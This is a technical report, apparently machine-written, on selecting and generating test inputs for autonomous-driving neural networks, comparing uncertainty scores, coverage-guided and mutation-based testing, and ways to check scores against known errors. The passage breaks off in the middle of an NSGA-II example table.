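# Generating test inputs that maximise model uncertainty for autonomous driving networks, compared with coverage-guided and mutation-based testing

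## What is tested, and why test inputs have to be chosen

An autonomous vehicle uses neural networks to turn camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the road or directly into driving commands. A neural network's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to example data, not from rules that someone wrote, so engineers cannot check it by reading its code. Instead, they run it on test inputs, compare its outputs with the right answers and study the mistakes. Right answers are far more expensive to obtain than inputs, so many researchers have studied how to choose which inputs to test. One approach is to find inputs on which the network is least sure of its output. The main alternatives are coverage-guided testing, which involves searching for inputs that activate new parts of the network, and mutation-based testing, which involves altering inputs or the network itself.

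In this report, the *network under test* is the trained network whose errors the tester wants to find, and a *candidate* is a possible test input that has not been labelled yet.

### What the networks do

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which a perception module detects and classifies objects, marks out the drivable area and estimates the positions and speeds of other road users. A planning module then chooses a path, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Companies have been merging these parts. The robotaxi company Waymo once had separate modules for spotting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, but has replaced them with fewer, larger models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). A pure end-to-end network converts pixels directly into steering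 commands. Waymo also trains its model end to end, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), but the model still produces explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. A tester can therefore still examine perception separately, even in a current system.

Four tasks come up often in the testing literature, and they differ in what the network outputs and what counts as a mistake.

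*Classification* gives one label to a whole input. Unal, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards robust autonomous driving systems through adversarial test set generation*, cut individual objects out of lidar scans and trained a network to sort them into nine classes, including pedestrian, bicycle, truck and animal. The network's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer, which is either right or wrong.

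*Object detection* returns a box and a class for each object in a scene. A detector can miss a pedestrian, put the box in the wrong place, classify the pedestrian as a cyclist, or detect a pedestrian who isn't there.

*Segmentation* assigns a class to every pixel. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a Hyundai network whose output is 512 by 336 pixels, so it makes 172,032 classifications per frame. The network can classify almost every pixel correctly and still get the edge of the road wrong, so a tester has to decide how much error makes a frame a failure.

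*Steering-angle regression* returns a single number, and how far it can be off before it counts as an error is a matter of convention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, counted an error when the predicted angle differed from the recorded one by more than a threshold, tried thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5, and averaged the counts. Regression also gives no class probabilities, so the tester must measure uncertainty another way, for instance by how much the prediction varies over repeated runs.

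### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is correct. For a program that sorts a list, the oracle can be a few lines of code that check that each item is no smaller than the one before. No similar check exists for whether an object is a cyclist. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) explains that if engineers could automate the oracle, they would not need the network. In practice the oracle is usually a person with a labelling tool.

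Labelling images by hand is slow. Annotators for *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a collection of street scenes, needed more than an hour and a half to label each image finely and under seven minutes to outline it coarsely. The images of fog, night, rain and snow in *ACDC* (2021) took 3.3 hours each. For *MUSES*, a dataset that adds lidar, radar and other sensors, Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) report 11,827 hours of labelling for 2,500 images, or more than four and a half hours each. Kim and colleagues calculated that segmenting one second of driving video cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars at the public price of a commercial labelling service in 2020, with three workers per image.

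Inputs, by contrast, are plentiful. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and its engineers can also use a simulator to produce purely synthetic camera and lidar data for a scene, setting the weather and time of day with a text prompt.

Testers can reduce their reliance on human labelling, but no method fully replaces it. They can run several networks on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of error, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) points out that networks which share a mistake will agree on it. A simulator can label images automatically from its record of the scene, provided that the rendered image matches that record and resembles what a camera would capture. Automatic labelling has also become good. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation...* (Klees, Heller and Rottmann, 2026) spreads a few human labels to similar-looking objects across a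 dataset. On COCO, a general collection of photographs, a detector trained on the resulting labels scored 40.5% average precision, against 40.9% with fully manual labels, at 1% of the labelling cost. However, this result concerns training, which can tolerate some wrong labels. In a test, each wrong label causes a false alarm or a missed error, and the images most worth testing are probably also hard to label automatically.

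So a tester has to choose which inputs to use. Suppose a team has built a roadside-object classifier with nine classes like those of Unal and colleagues. It has 10,000 unlabelled images from test drives and can pay people to label 200 of them, which is its *labelling budget*. Unknown to the team, the classifier is wrong on 500 of the 10,000. Picking 200 images at random should find about ten errors, while a perfect choice would find 200. Any useful method for choosing will find a number between these two. Later sections use this example to compare methods.

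(Why 200? Budgets are often arbitrary. *AdaStop* (2026) replaces the fixed budget with a rule: stop labelling once the share of new labels that reveal a fault drops below *c/v*, where *c* is the cost of one label and *v* the value of finding one fault. If a label costs 1 dollar and the team values a fault at 20, the cut-off is 5%. Random picking in the example would just break even.)

### Three jobs under one name

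Test selection, test generation and test coverage are different tasks, although a single paper often covers all three and sometimes uses the same formula for each.

*Generation* makes candidates that did not exist before, such as a rainy version of a dry street.

*Ranking* orders a fixed pool so that people label the most promising candidates first. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) adopts a formal definition from traditional software testing, in which a function gives each possible ordering of the test set a value and the aim is to find an ordering of high value. Keeping only the first 200 candidates, for example, turns a ranking into a selection.

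Judging *adequacy* means deciding whether a whole test suite is thorough enough to stop testing. The result need not single out any individual image.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists generation, optimisation (its term for ranking and selection) and adequacy analysis as separate activities, but the workflow it describes uses one coverage number for all three. Evidence that a measure works for one activity can then easily be mistaken for evidence that it works for another. Surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's neuron activations lie from those seen on the training data, began as a way to judge test suites. Kim and colleagues used it at Hyundai to decide which video frames people could leave unlabelled, and reported savings of up to 50% with negligible loss of accuracy in the evaluation. This is good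 evidence that surprise adequacy is useful for ranking inputs, but it does not establish that a suite full of surprising images is thorough.

Industry seems to most want a way to judge whether testing is adequate, but research has mostly addressed how to generate tests. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners at a carmaker to rate twelve open problems in testing driving systems. Two tied for first place, with 4.4 out of 5: how testing should change for end-to-end systems, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. Their literature search found sixteen relevant papers on the first problem, all chiefly about generating critical scenarios, and one on the second.

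The choice of test inputs also depends on the tester's purpose. Zhang and colleagues distinguish finding faults from estimating a network's accuracy and from choosing data for retraining. In the running example, the 200 most suspicious images might contain 100 errors, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier is right half the time. The random 200 are much better for estimating accuracy, and their estimate would typically be off by about one and a half percentage points. The 100 errors may not all have separate causes either. If the classifier is bad at recognising cyclists at dusk, that one fault may account for most of them, so Zhang and colleagues also group the mispredicted inputs by similarity and count the groups.

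### Three ideas about where errors hide

The uncertainty-based approach uses the network's output to choose test inputs. A classifier that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 clearly favours the first, but if it gives both about 0.5, a slight change in the image could change its answer. *DeepGini* (2019) ranks inputs by this kind of uncertainty, expecting the network to be wrong more often on uncertain inputs. The tester computes an *uncertainty score* for each candidate, which is higher when the network is less sure, and labels the highest-scoring ones. The score can also guide the generation of new inputs. Unal and colleagues added small amounts of noise to lidar data and searched for the noise that made the network most uncertain. Because this approach ranks confident predictions last, it can miss mistakes that the network makes with high confidence.

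Coverage-guided testing measures how much of the network's interior the tests have exercised. It is modelled on code coverage. Programmers measure how many lines of a program their tests have run, since a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that it never reaches. Guo and colleagues credit DeepXplore, a 2017 system, with extending this idea to neural networks. DeepXplore treats neurons as the counterpart of lines and counts a neuron as covered once some test pushes its output above a threshold. Testers hope that inputs that activate unused neurons will also bring out untested behaviour. Coverage is a less direct guide to errors than the uncertainty score, because activating a neuron for the first time is not in itself a sign of an error.

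Mutation-based testing deliberately changes either the input or the network. *Input mutation* generates new test inputs. The tester takes an image with a known label and blurs it, rotates it or adds rain. A stop sign in the rain is still a stop sign, so the old label usually carries over, which reduces the oracle problem. *Model mutation* is mainly a way to judge whether a test suite is adequate. The tester damages the network, for instance by removing a layer, and the suite is weak if it doesn't detect the damage. Coverage-guided tools commonly use input mutation too, mutating images and using coverage to decide which ones to keep.

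### Two reasons for a network to be unsure

A high uncertainty score can mean that the network has not learned enough or that the image does not contain enough information. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gave the field its usual definitions of these two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, which enough data would remove. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is noise in the observation, which remains however much data one collects. In the paper's street-scene examples, a segmentation network showed high aleatoric uncertainty along object outlines and for distant objects, and high epistemic uncertainty on a footpath that it failed to segment.

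For the roadside classifier, a horse-drawn carriage would be an epistemic case if the training data contained none, because any person can label it and adding carriages to the data should help. A figure behind a raindrop on the lens is an aleatoric case. Brödermann and colleagues found many such regions, which were too dark, blurred or wet to read, and had annotators mark them as unknown. A tester with 200 labels would rather use them on carriages. The car still has to respond sensibly when a raindrop blocks its view, but asking it to identify the object is the wrong way to test that.

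The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. In a second round of annotation, Brödermann and colleagues gave their annotators lidar readings, neighbouring video frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. The annotators could then label some of the regions they had been unable to identify from one camera frame. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the general point that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data or another sensor.

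Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty also depends on which inputs the data covers. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions of input, where all the training data comes from the first and carries no information about the second. By the standard measure, the second region has one bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. A single observation from that region removes it completely, while no amount of further data from the first region reduces it. The proof concerns an artificial example, but the same applies to driving, where another million frames from roads without carriages would teach a classifier nothing about carriages. Young also shows that when the second region makes up only a small share of the data, a sample has to be about as large as one divided by that share before it is of much use. If one frame in 100,000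 shows a carriage, the team's 10,000 images most likely include none, so no method of ranking them would find one. This is a strong reason to generate candidates as well as rank them.

*Position* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the spread of the softmax probabilities, the easiest uncertainty measure to compute from a classifier, reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A team that ranks its images by softmax alone may therefore find many images with raindrops near the top of the list, and an image of a carriage that the network confidently misclassifies as a truck near the bottom.

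## Choosing an uncertainty score and checking that it tracks errors

Softmax probabilities are a natural place to start because a classifier computes them every time it labels an image, but they may rate images with raindrops as more uncertain than images with carriages. Other scores require the tester to run the network many times, or run several networks, and measure how much the answers differ. No score has performed best across networks and datasets, so a tester should check the chosen score against known errors before relying on it.

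### Scores from a single run

Suppose a classifier with K classes gives an image the probabilities p₁ to p_K. Let p₍₁₎ be the largest and p₍₂₎ the second largest. The table shows four common scores and their values for two images. For image A, the roadside classifier gives pedestrian 0.50, bicycle 0.49 and truck 0.01. For image B, it gives pedestrian 0.40, bicycle 0.30 and truck 0.30.

| Score | Formula | Image A | Image B |
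|---|---|---|---|
| One minus maximum softmax probability | 1 − p₍₁₎ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One minus margin | 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.74 | 1.09 |
| Gini score | 1 − Σ pᵢ² | 0.51 | 0.66 |

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises to ln K when all K classes are equally likely. The Gini score, which DeepGini uses, is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the probabilities differ.

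The margin ranks A as more uncertain, while the other three scores rank B as more uncertain. The margin depends only on the gap between the two leading classes, which are almost tied in A. One minus the maximum depends only on the leading class, which has a lower probability in B. Entropy and the Gini score use every class, and B spreads its probability over three classes, whereas A gives the truck almost none.

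The better ranking depends on the tester's purpose. If the probabilities were accurate, the network would be wrong on 60% of images like B and 50% of images like A, so a tester looking for errors should label B first. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) explains that a small margin means the image is close to the boundary between two classes. A slight change could then flip the answer, so A, with its smaller margin, is the better starting point for a tester who plans to alter images.

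With only two classes, all four scores give the same ranking, since each depends only on the larger probability. Results from Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, support this. They ranked test inputs for 14 pairs of dataset and network, and rated each ranking by how early the errors came. A rating of 1 means that all the errors came first, and a random order got between 0.51 and 0.65. On film reviews, which the networks sorted into positive and negative, the four scores had identical ratings, 0.785 for one network and 0.725 for the other. On photographs with 200 classes, the ratings differed over the first 500 inputs. Entropy got 0.903 and the margin 0.820 for one network, but for another entropy got 0.886 and the margin 0.905.

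### Scores from repeated runs

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* the tester leaves it on and runs the same image T times, each time with a slightly different network. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) credits Gal and Ghahramani with showing that these runs approximate a Bayesian calculation, which averages over many plausible settings of the network's parameters instead of using one.

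If the runs give the values y₁ to y_T for some output, and ȳ is their mean, the *variance* is (1/T) Σ (yₜ − ȳ)². Suppose that five runs on one image all give pedestrian a probability of 0.5, while five runs on another give 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so no score computed from the mean can tell the images apart. The variance can. It is 0 for the first image. For the second, four runs differ from the mean by 0.4 and one does not differ at all, so the variance is 4 × 0.16 / 5 = 0.128. (Some papers divide by T − 1 instead, which gives 0.16. The ranking stays the same as long as every image gets the same number of runs.)

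*Mutual information* measures this disagreement over all classes. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs. If pedestrian and bicycle are the only classes in the example, the averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.69 for both images. Each run on the first image also has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. Most runs on the second image are confident, and their average entropy is 0.40, so the mutual information is 0.29. A figure behind a raindrop should behave like the first image, because it is equally ambiguous to every version of the network. A horse-drawn carriage should behave more like the second, because the training data does not determine how to classify it, although the versions may instead all agree on the same wrong label.

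The *variation ratio* uses only the predicted labels. It is the share of runs that do not return the most common one. If 50 runs return bicycle 35 times, pedestrian 12 times and truck three times, the ratio is 1 − 35/50 = 0.30. Zhang, Du and colleagues also define a variant, the share of runs that differ from the network's ordinary prediction, made with dropout off. If that prediction was pedestrian, the variant gives 1 − 12/50 = 0.76. The variant suits testing better, because the tester wants to know whether the ordinary prediction is wrong. When every dropout run returns the right label but the ordinary prediction is wrong, the plain ratio is 0 and the variant is 1.

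A *deep ensemble* consists of several separately trained networks. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained copies of a steering network from different random starting parameters and used the variance of their outputs as the score. The other formulas also work if each network's output takes the place of one run's output. An ensemble's disagreement mostly reflects how hard an image is for networks of that kind. To learn about the network under test, the tester can again compare its output with the ensemble's.

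Zhang, Du and colleagues compared the margin with four dropout scores on image classifiers. They measured how often each score ranked an adversarial image (one altered slightly to cause an error) above a correctly classified one. On three small networks, the margin did so more than 99% of the time and mutual information 82% to 92%. For one of the four attacks on a larger network, the figures fell to 79% and 72% respectively.

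These results probably overstate how well the margin tracks errors. Attacks of this kind tend to stop as soon as the predicted class changes, when the top two classes are almost tied. The average margin was below 0.1 for most sets of attack images, but between 0.38 and 0.66 for errors produced by random mutation. Natural driving errors may be more like those from random mutation.

Dropout scores also depend on the *dropout rate*, the share of neurons switched off in each run. If the rate is too high, the runs disagree even on easy images. In the same study, about three in ten dropout runs misclassified handwritten digits that the ordinary network, which was 99% accurate, had classified correctly. A tester therefore has to tune the rate, which softmax scores don't require.

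### Disagreement between training checkpoints

Liu and colleagues obtain many networks from a single training run by using *checkpoints*, the copies of a network that engineers often save during training. They expect predictions on easy inputs to settle early, and predictions on inputs the network is likely to get wrong to keep changing. For each input, their method, NCIP, compares a checkpoint's probabilities with those of the final network, adds up the absolute differences over all classes and halves the total. If the final network gives pedestrian 0.6 and bicycle 0.4, and an earlier checkpoint gave them 0.2 and 0.8, the result is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. NCIP averages this value over 30 checkpoints.

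NCIP chooses checkpoints based on a pattern called *neural collapse*. A classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and late in training these vectors tend to spread out at equal angles. NCIP measures how uneven the angles are at each checkpoint from the last 90% of training, and picks 30 that cover the range of unevenness. It then puts the disagreement and one minus the margin on a common scale and adds them.

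On the ratings described above, NCIP ranked the full test set better than all twelve rival methods on 13 of the 14 pairs of dataset and network. Over the first 500 inputs, it was best on nine pairs. Its gain over plain softmax was modest on the ten image pairs, where NCIP averaged 0.929 and one minus the maximum probability averaged 0.916. The gain was larger on text. Over all 14 pairs, checkpoint disagreement alone averaged 0.885, almost the same as the 0.883 for one minus the maximum probability. NCIP averaged 0.909, and most of that improvement came from how it picks its checkpoints, so a tester who averages over whatever checkpoints are available should not expect the same results.

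The experiments used digits, clothing, small photographs and text, but no driving data. For a steering network, a tester could try using the variance of the predicted angle across checkpoints as the uncertainty score.

Monte Carlo dropout did badly in the same comparison. For two networks trained to sort photographs into 100 classes, it scored 0.487 and 0.510, below the 0.56 for a random order. One possible reason is that engineers usually train these types of network without dropout, so switching neurons off may have damaged them.

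### Steering, segmentation and detection

Steering networks have no softmax output, so testers usually use the variance of the predicted angle over repeated runs as the uncertainty score. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used Monte Carlo dropout this way to compare a small self-driving car with its simulated twin. They made 64 runs per image in the simulator and 16 on the physical car, where the lower number let the car process about 20 images a second.

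Another option is to add a classifier to the network. *CARIL* (2025) describes a steering network with a second output that gives a confidence value. In its examples, the confidence is 95% while the car holds its lane and 47% as it drifts out. Adding the classifier requires changing and retraining the network, so this option suits a team that is still designing one.

End-to-end networks that plan a path have many outputs, so the tester must decide which ones to compare. The system in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) predicts many candidate paths, each with eight points. The researchers convert each path into a target speed and a heading, and use the variance of the speeds as the uncertainty score. They leave out the heading partly because they calculate it in a way that depends on speed.

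In segmentation, the network produces a score for every pixel, but the tester needs one number per image. The default is to average the pixel scores, which can hide a small but important region. For example, in a frame of 172,032 pixels, the size of the Hyundai network's output, a pedestrian might cover 1,000 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.9 each. If every other pixel has 0.05, the average is 0.055, so a frame with 0.06 everywhere would rank higher. A tester could instead slide a small window over the image and use the highest average found in any position, which would be about 0.9 here if the window fits inside the pedestrian.

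*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr et al., 2026) compared rules for combining pixel uncertainties into one image score on ten datasets, most of them medical or biological. Averaging over the whole image ranked among the worst rules for detecting failures. The best rule averaged only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the network had assigned to foreground objects. But plain averaging did better on the street scenes, which combined video-game images like those in the training data with real photographs. The network made few confident mistakes there, and most of its errors were on the unfamiliar photographs. The study is therefore weaker evidence against averaging in driving than its overall ranking suggests.

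Adding up the scores within each object can favour large objects. *ValUES* (2024) found that, on medical scans, the total grew with object size, and that dividing by size removed the link. Without that division, a nearby truck could outrank a distant pedestrian simply because it covers more pixels.

Repeated runs do not reliably help in segmentation. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tested 39 configurations on real and simulated street scenes. The configurations included dropout, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the image, and earlier video frames. None was consistently best, and the result could change with the dataset or the network's architecture. When the network also had to separate individual objects, such as two adjacent cars, an ordinary single run was often the best way to detect failures.

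Object detection adds a matching problem, because each run returns its own list of boxes and the tester has to work out which boxes refer to the same object before measuring how much they vary. Catak, Yue and Ali (2021), in *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, made an early attempt with three detectors and 20 dropout runs per image. They grouped boxes whose centres were close together. For each group, they measured the area of the smallest convex shape around each corner's positions across the runs. They averaged these areas over the corners, then over the objects, to score the image.

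Higher uncertainty scores correlated with less accurate boxes, but often only weakly. Across 108 combinations of detector, dataset and dropout rate, the correlation between the score and the overlap of predicted and true boxes ranged from −0.13 to −0.78. The two weakest correlations were not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the paper's text describes all of them as significant. The strongest came from a dataset in which each image usually shows one car, which made matching easy. On KITTI, a set of busier street scenes, no correlation was stronger than −0.44. Objects that no run detects produce no boxes, so they add nothing to the score, and on KITTI the detectors found only 19% to 36% of the labelled objects.

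*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) requires matched boxes to overlap substantially and have the same class. It also lowers an object's confidence when only some runs find it. If two of five runs detect a cyclist, with a highest confidence of 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32. The method still cannot flag an object that every run misses, but it now treats one that appears in only some runs as uncertain. Its detector can also produce five sets of boxes in a single pass by starting from five different groups of learned search points.

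In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), dropout and deep ensembles gave worse 3D detections and worse uncertainty estimates than methods that need only one run, and adding runs did not help. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of grouping boxes when many objects are close together. They used nuScenes, a driving dataset with more objects per scene and more classes than KITTI, which earlier researchers had used to test the same approach.

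### What the scores cost

| Score | What the tester needs | Runs per input | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | Output probabilities | 1 | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Access to the network's layers | 5 to 100 in the studies above | None if the network already has dropout |
| Deep ensemble | Training data and code | One per network, for example 5 | One training run per network |
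| Checkpoint disagreement | Copies saved during training | 30 | None |

Testers ranking stored images are usually limited more by what they can access than by computing time. On a machine with eight graphics cards, Liu and colleagues needed 19 seconds to rank a test set with softmax scores on one of their largest networks. Dropout took about 12 and a half minutes, and NCIP took just over six, plus two and a half to choose the checkpoints. All three methods take little time compared with labelling by hand. But a tester who receives a finished network from a supplier may have no checkpoints or training data, and may not be able to change the network's layers.

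Sources differ on whether dropout needs extra training. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) describes both dropout and ensembles as unsuitable for an already trained detector. Catak and colleagues, however, inserted dropout layers into trained detectors and kept the existing weights. This avoids retraining, but the altered detector may behave differently from the one under test.

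Computing time matters more when the score is needed while the car is moving. Yang and colleagues found that the last stages of their detector took 10.7 milliseconds for one ordinary run, 18.4 for five dropout runs in parallel and 53.4 for a five-member ensemble run in sequence. The ensemble also needed twice as many parameters, even though its members shared the first part of the network.

### Checking the score against known errors

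Before spending the labelling budget, the tester should find out whether wrong predictions really do get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Pick one wrong prediction and one right prediction at random. The AUROC is the probability that the wrong one has the higher uncertainty score, with a tie counting as half:

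AUROC = P(wrong scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

A value of 1 means that every error outranks every correct prediction, and 0.5 means that the score is no better than chance.

Suppose a tester has labels for six images. The network is wrong on two, with uncertainty scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and right on four, with scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes eight pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The error at 0.7 has a higher score than all four correct predictions, for 4 points. The error at 0.4 has a higher score than two and ties with one, which counts as half, for 2.5 points. The AUROC is 6.5/8, or about 0.81. Ties are common when the score is a variation ratio from a few runs, since five runs can only give multiples of 0.2.

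Six images are far too few in practice, and the number of errors matters more than the number of images. If the roadside team labelled 200 random images for this check, it would use up its whole budget and find only about ten errors. A score with a true AUROC of 0.80 could then easily have a measured AUROC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97. If the team instead has 2,000 labelled images left over from development, including 100 errors, the range narrows to about 0.75 to 0.85. These images must not come from the training set, where the network makes unusually few mistakes. They should also be a random sample, because labelling only the highest-scoring images would not show how well the score works on the rest.

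The labelled images should resemble the ones the team wants to rank. Smith and Ferrie found that failure detection got much worse when they trained a network on real street scenes and tested it on simulated ones, or the reverse. The team may need to recheck a score that works on dry summer roads before using it on snowy ones.

If the tester tunes the score, say by trying several dropout rates, the check needs images that were not used for tuning. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), for example, split its test patients in half, used one half to work out how to combine several scores, and measured the AUROC on the other half and at outside hospitals.

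For steering and segmentation, the AUROC may change with the threshold for counting an output as wrong. The *area under the risk-coverage curve* doesn't need this threshold. To calculate it, the tester sorts the images from least to most uncertain, finds the average error of the first image, the first two, the first three and so on, and averages the results. A lower value is better, but a more accurate network also gets a lower value, so this measure can only compare uncertainty scores fairly on the same network.

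The AUROC also covers the whole ranking, while the roadside team will label only the top 2%. Two scores with the same AUROC can put different numbers of errors in that 2%, so counting the errors among the highest-scoring labelled images is also useful.

### Why calibration is a different property

A classifier is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. *ShiftGuard* (2026), for instance, computes it by sorting predictions into 15 equal ranges of confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to ranges that contain more images.

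A classifier can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking images by how likely it is to be wrong. If it gives its top class a probability of 0.95 on every image and is right 95% of the time, its uncertainty score is the same for every image, so its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a classifier that gives 0.99 to every correct answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1 but is poorly calibrated, because every answer given 0.98 is wrong. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can change the calibration but not the AUROC.

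In some of Smith and Ferrie's experiments on real networks, repeated runs improved calibration by more than 10% but made failure detection worse than with a single run. Better calibration therefore does not show that a method finds more errors. Some useful scores, such as the variance of a steering angle, cannot be calibrated in this sense because they are not probabilities, but a tester can still measure their AUROC.

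Calibration matters for estimating the number of errors. If the roadside classifier were calibrated, summing one minus the maximum probability over all 10,000 images would give roughly 500, the true number of errors. If it were overconfident, the sum might be 200, and the team would underestimate how often the classifier fails, even if the ranking put every error at the top.

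## Searching for inputs that raise the uncertainty score

A tester can use the uncertainty score to generate new test inputs as well as to rank existing ones. The tester alters an image and keeps the changes that make the network less sure. This search needs no labels, because the score comes from the network's own outputs. But a network can become unsure without becoming wrong, so many searches add a second goal that rewards errors directly.

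### The search loop

Most searches repeat the same steps:

1. Start from a *seed*, such as a photo or a random set of simulator settings.
2. Alter it in several ways to make new candidates.
3. Run the network on each candidate and compute the uncertainty score.
4. Discard candidates that have changed too much, and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.
5. Return to step 2 with the survivors, and stop when the computing budget runs out or the score no longer rises.

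Suppose the roadside team starts from a photo of a bicycle, which the classifier labels correctly with a top probability of 0.95. The team makes three altered copies. Blurring lowers the probability to 0.93, darkening lowers it to 0.80, and shifting the image sideways raises it to 0.96. The team keeps the darkened copy and alters it next. After several rounds, the classifier assigns 0.48 to bicycle and 0.47 to pedestrian.

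Without the limit in step 4, the search could darken the photo until nobody could identify the bicycle. The final image doesn't produce an error, since the classifier still answers bicycle. Uncertainty scores can be a very poor guide to errors. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes an attack that distorts a network's uncertainty scores without affecting its accuracy.

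Generating inputs also takes more computation than ranking them. Scoring the team's 10,000 images with 20 dropout runs each takes 200,000 runs. A search from each of 200 seeds, with 1,200 candidates per search and 20 dropout runs per candidate, takes 4.8 million runs. With a softmax score, which needs one run per candidate, the same searches take 240,000.

### Ranking, gradients and genetic search

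Ranking a fixed pool uses the loop without step 2. All the images come from real test drives, but the team can find only errors that those images trigger.

The 200 images that the team labels may also be near-copies of each other. *DeepGD* (2023) addresses this by searching for a set of images with both a high total Gini score and varied content. Each candidate set contains as many images as the team can label. The method creates no new images, but it should waste fewer labels on repeats of the same fault.

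*Gradient ascent* does create new images. The gradient of the uncertainty score shows how the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The tester moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score:

x ← x + η ∇U(x)

Here x is the image, U is the uncertainty score and η is the step size. After each step, the tester pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the seed.

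The two-class case shows a limitation of this method. If the network gives pedestrian a probability of p, the Gini score is 2p(1 − p). Its slope with respect to the difference between the two raw scores that go into the softmax is 2p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The magnitude of this slope is 0.144 at p = 0.9 but only 0.0002 at p = 0.9999, so plain gradient ascent barely changes an image that the network classifies with very high confidence. At p = 0.5, the boundary between the classes, the slope is zero and the search stops without crossing. An ordinary adversarial attack instead increases the *loss*, the penalty for a wrong answer in training, and so continues past the boundary towards a misclassification with high confidence.

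Searching for inputs that raise uncertainty can also help find inputs that the model gets wrong. In *Exploiting epistemic uncertainty of the deep learning models to generate adversarial samples*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021) used dropout uncertainty to guide attacks on small images. Their hybrid attack raised the success rate from 82.6% to 85.4% on handwritten digits, from 82.9% to 89.9% on clothing, and from 88.1% to 90.0% on small photographs.

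Following the gradient of the dropout variance may not be the best way to raise it. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacking the ordinary softmax score disturbed the dropout variance more than attacking the variance directly did. This may be because a variance estimated from ten random runs is noisy, which makes its gradient noisy too. Allowing larger changes to the image did not always strengthen the attack, and the largest limit tested sometimes weakened it.

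A tester can use gradients only with access to the network's parameters, and only if every step between the altered quantity and the score is differentiable. Most simulators are not differentiable, so the tester usually cannot compute the gradient of the score with respect to the position of a parked truck, for example.

*Genetic search* needs only the scores. It keeps a *population* of candidates, combines pairs of them (*crossover*), makes random changes (*mutation*) and selects the better ones for the next round. It can also pursue goals other than maximum uncertainty. Zhang, Du and colleagues compared the confidence of a single run with the spread over repeated runs, and found that ordinary images and existing adversarial images each follow typical patterns. They then used a genetic algorithm to generate images that break these patterns, and tested whether these images could get past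 defences against adversarial attacks.

### How NSGA-II works

Testers usually have several goals at once, such as high uncertainty, a small change to the image and variety among the results. These goals conflict, since a larger change makes it easier to confuse the network. NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II, optimises the goals together without first merging them into one number. Deb, Pratap and colleagues introduced it in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002), and both of the main experiments in this section use it.

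The algorithm depends on *dominance*. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The table shows six altered images. The tester wants a small change to the image and a low top probability from the classifier.

| Image | Size of change | Top probability | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 |
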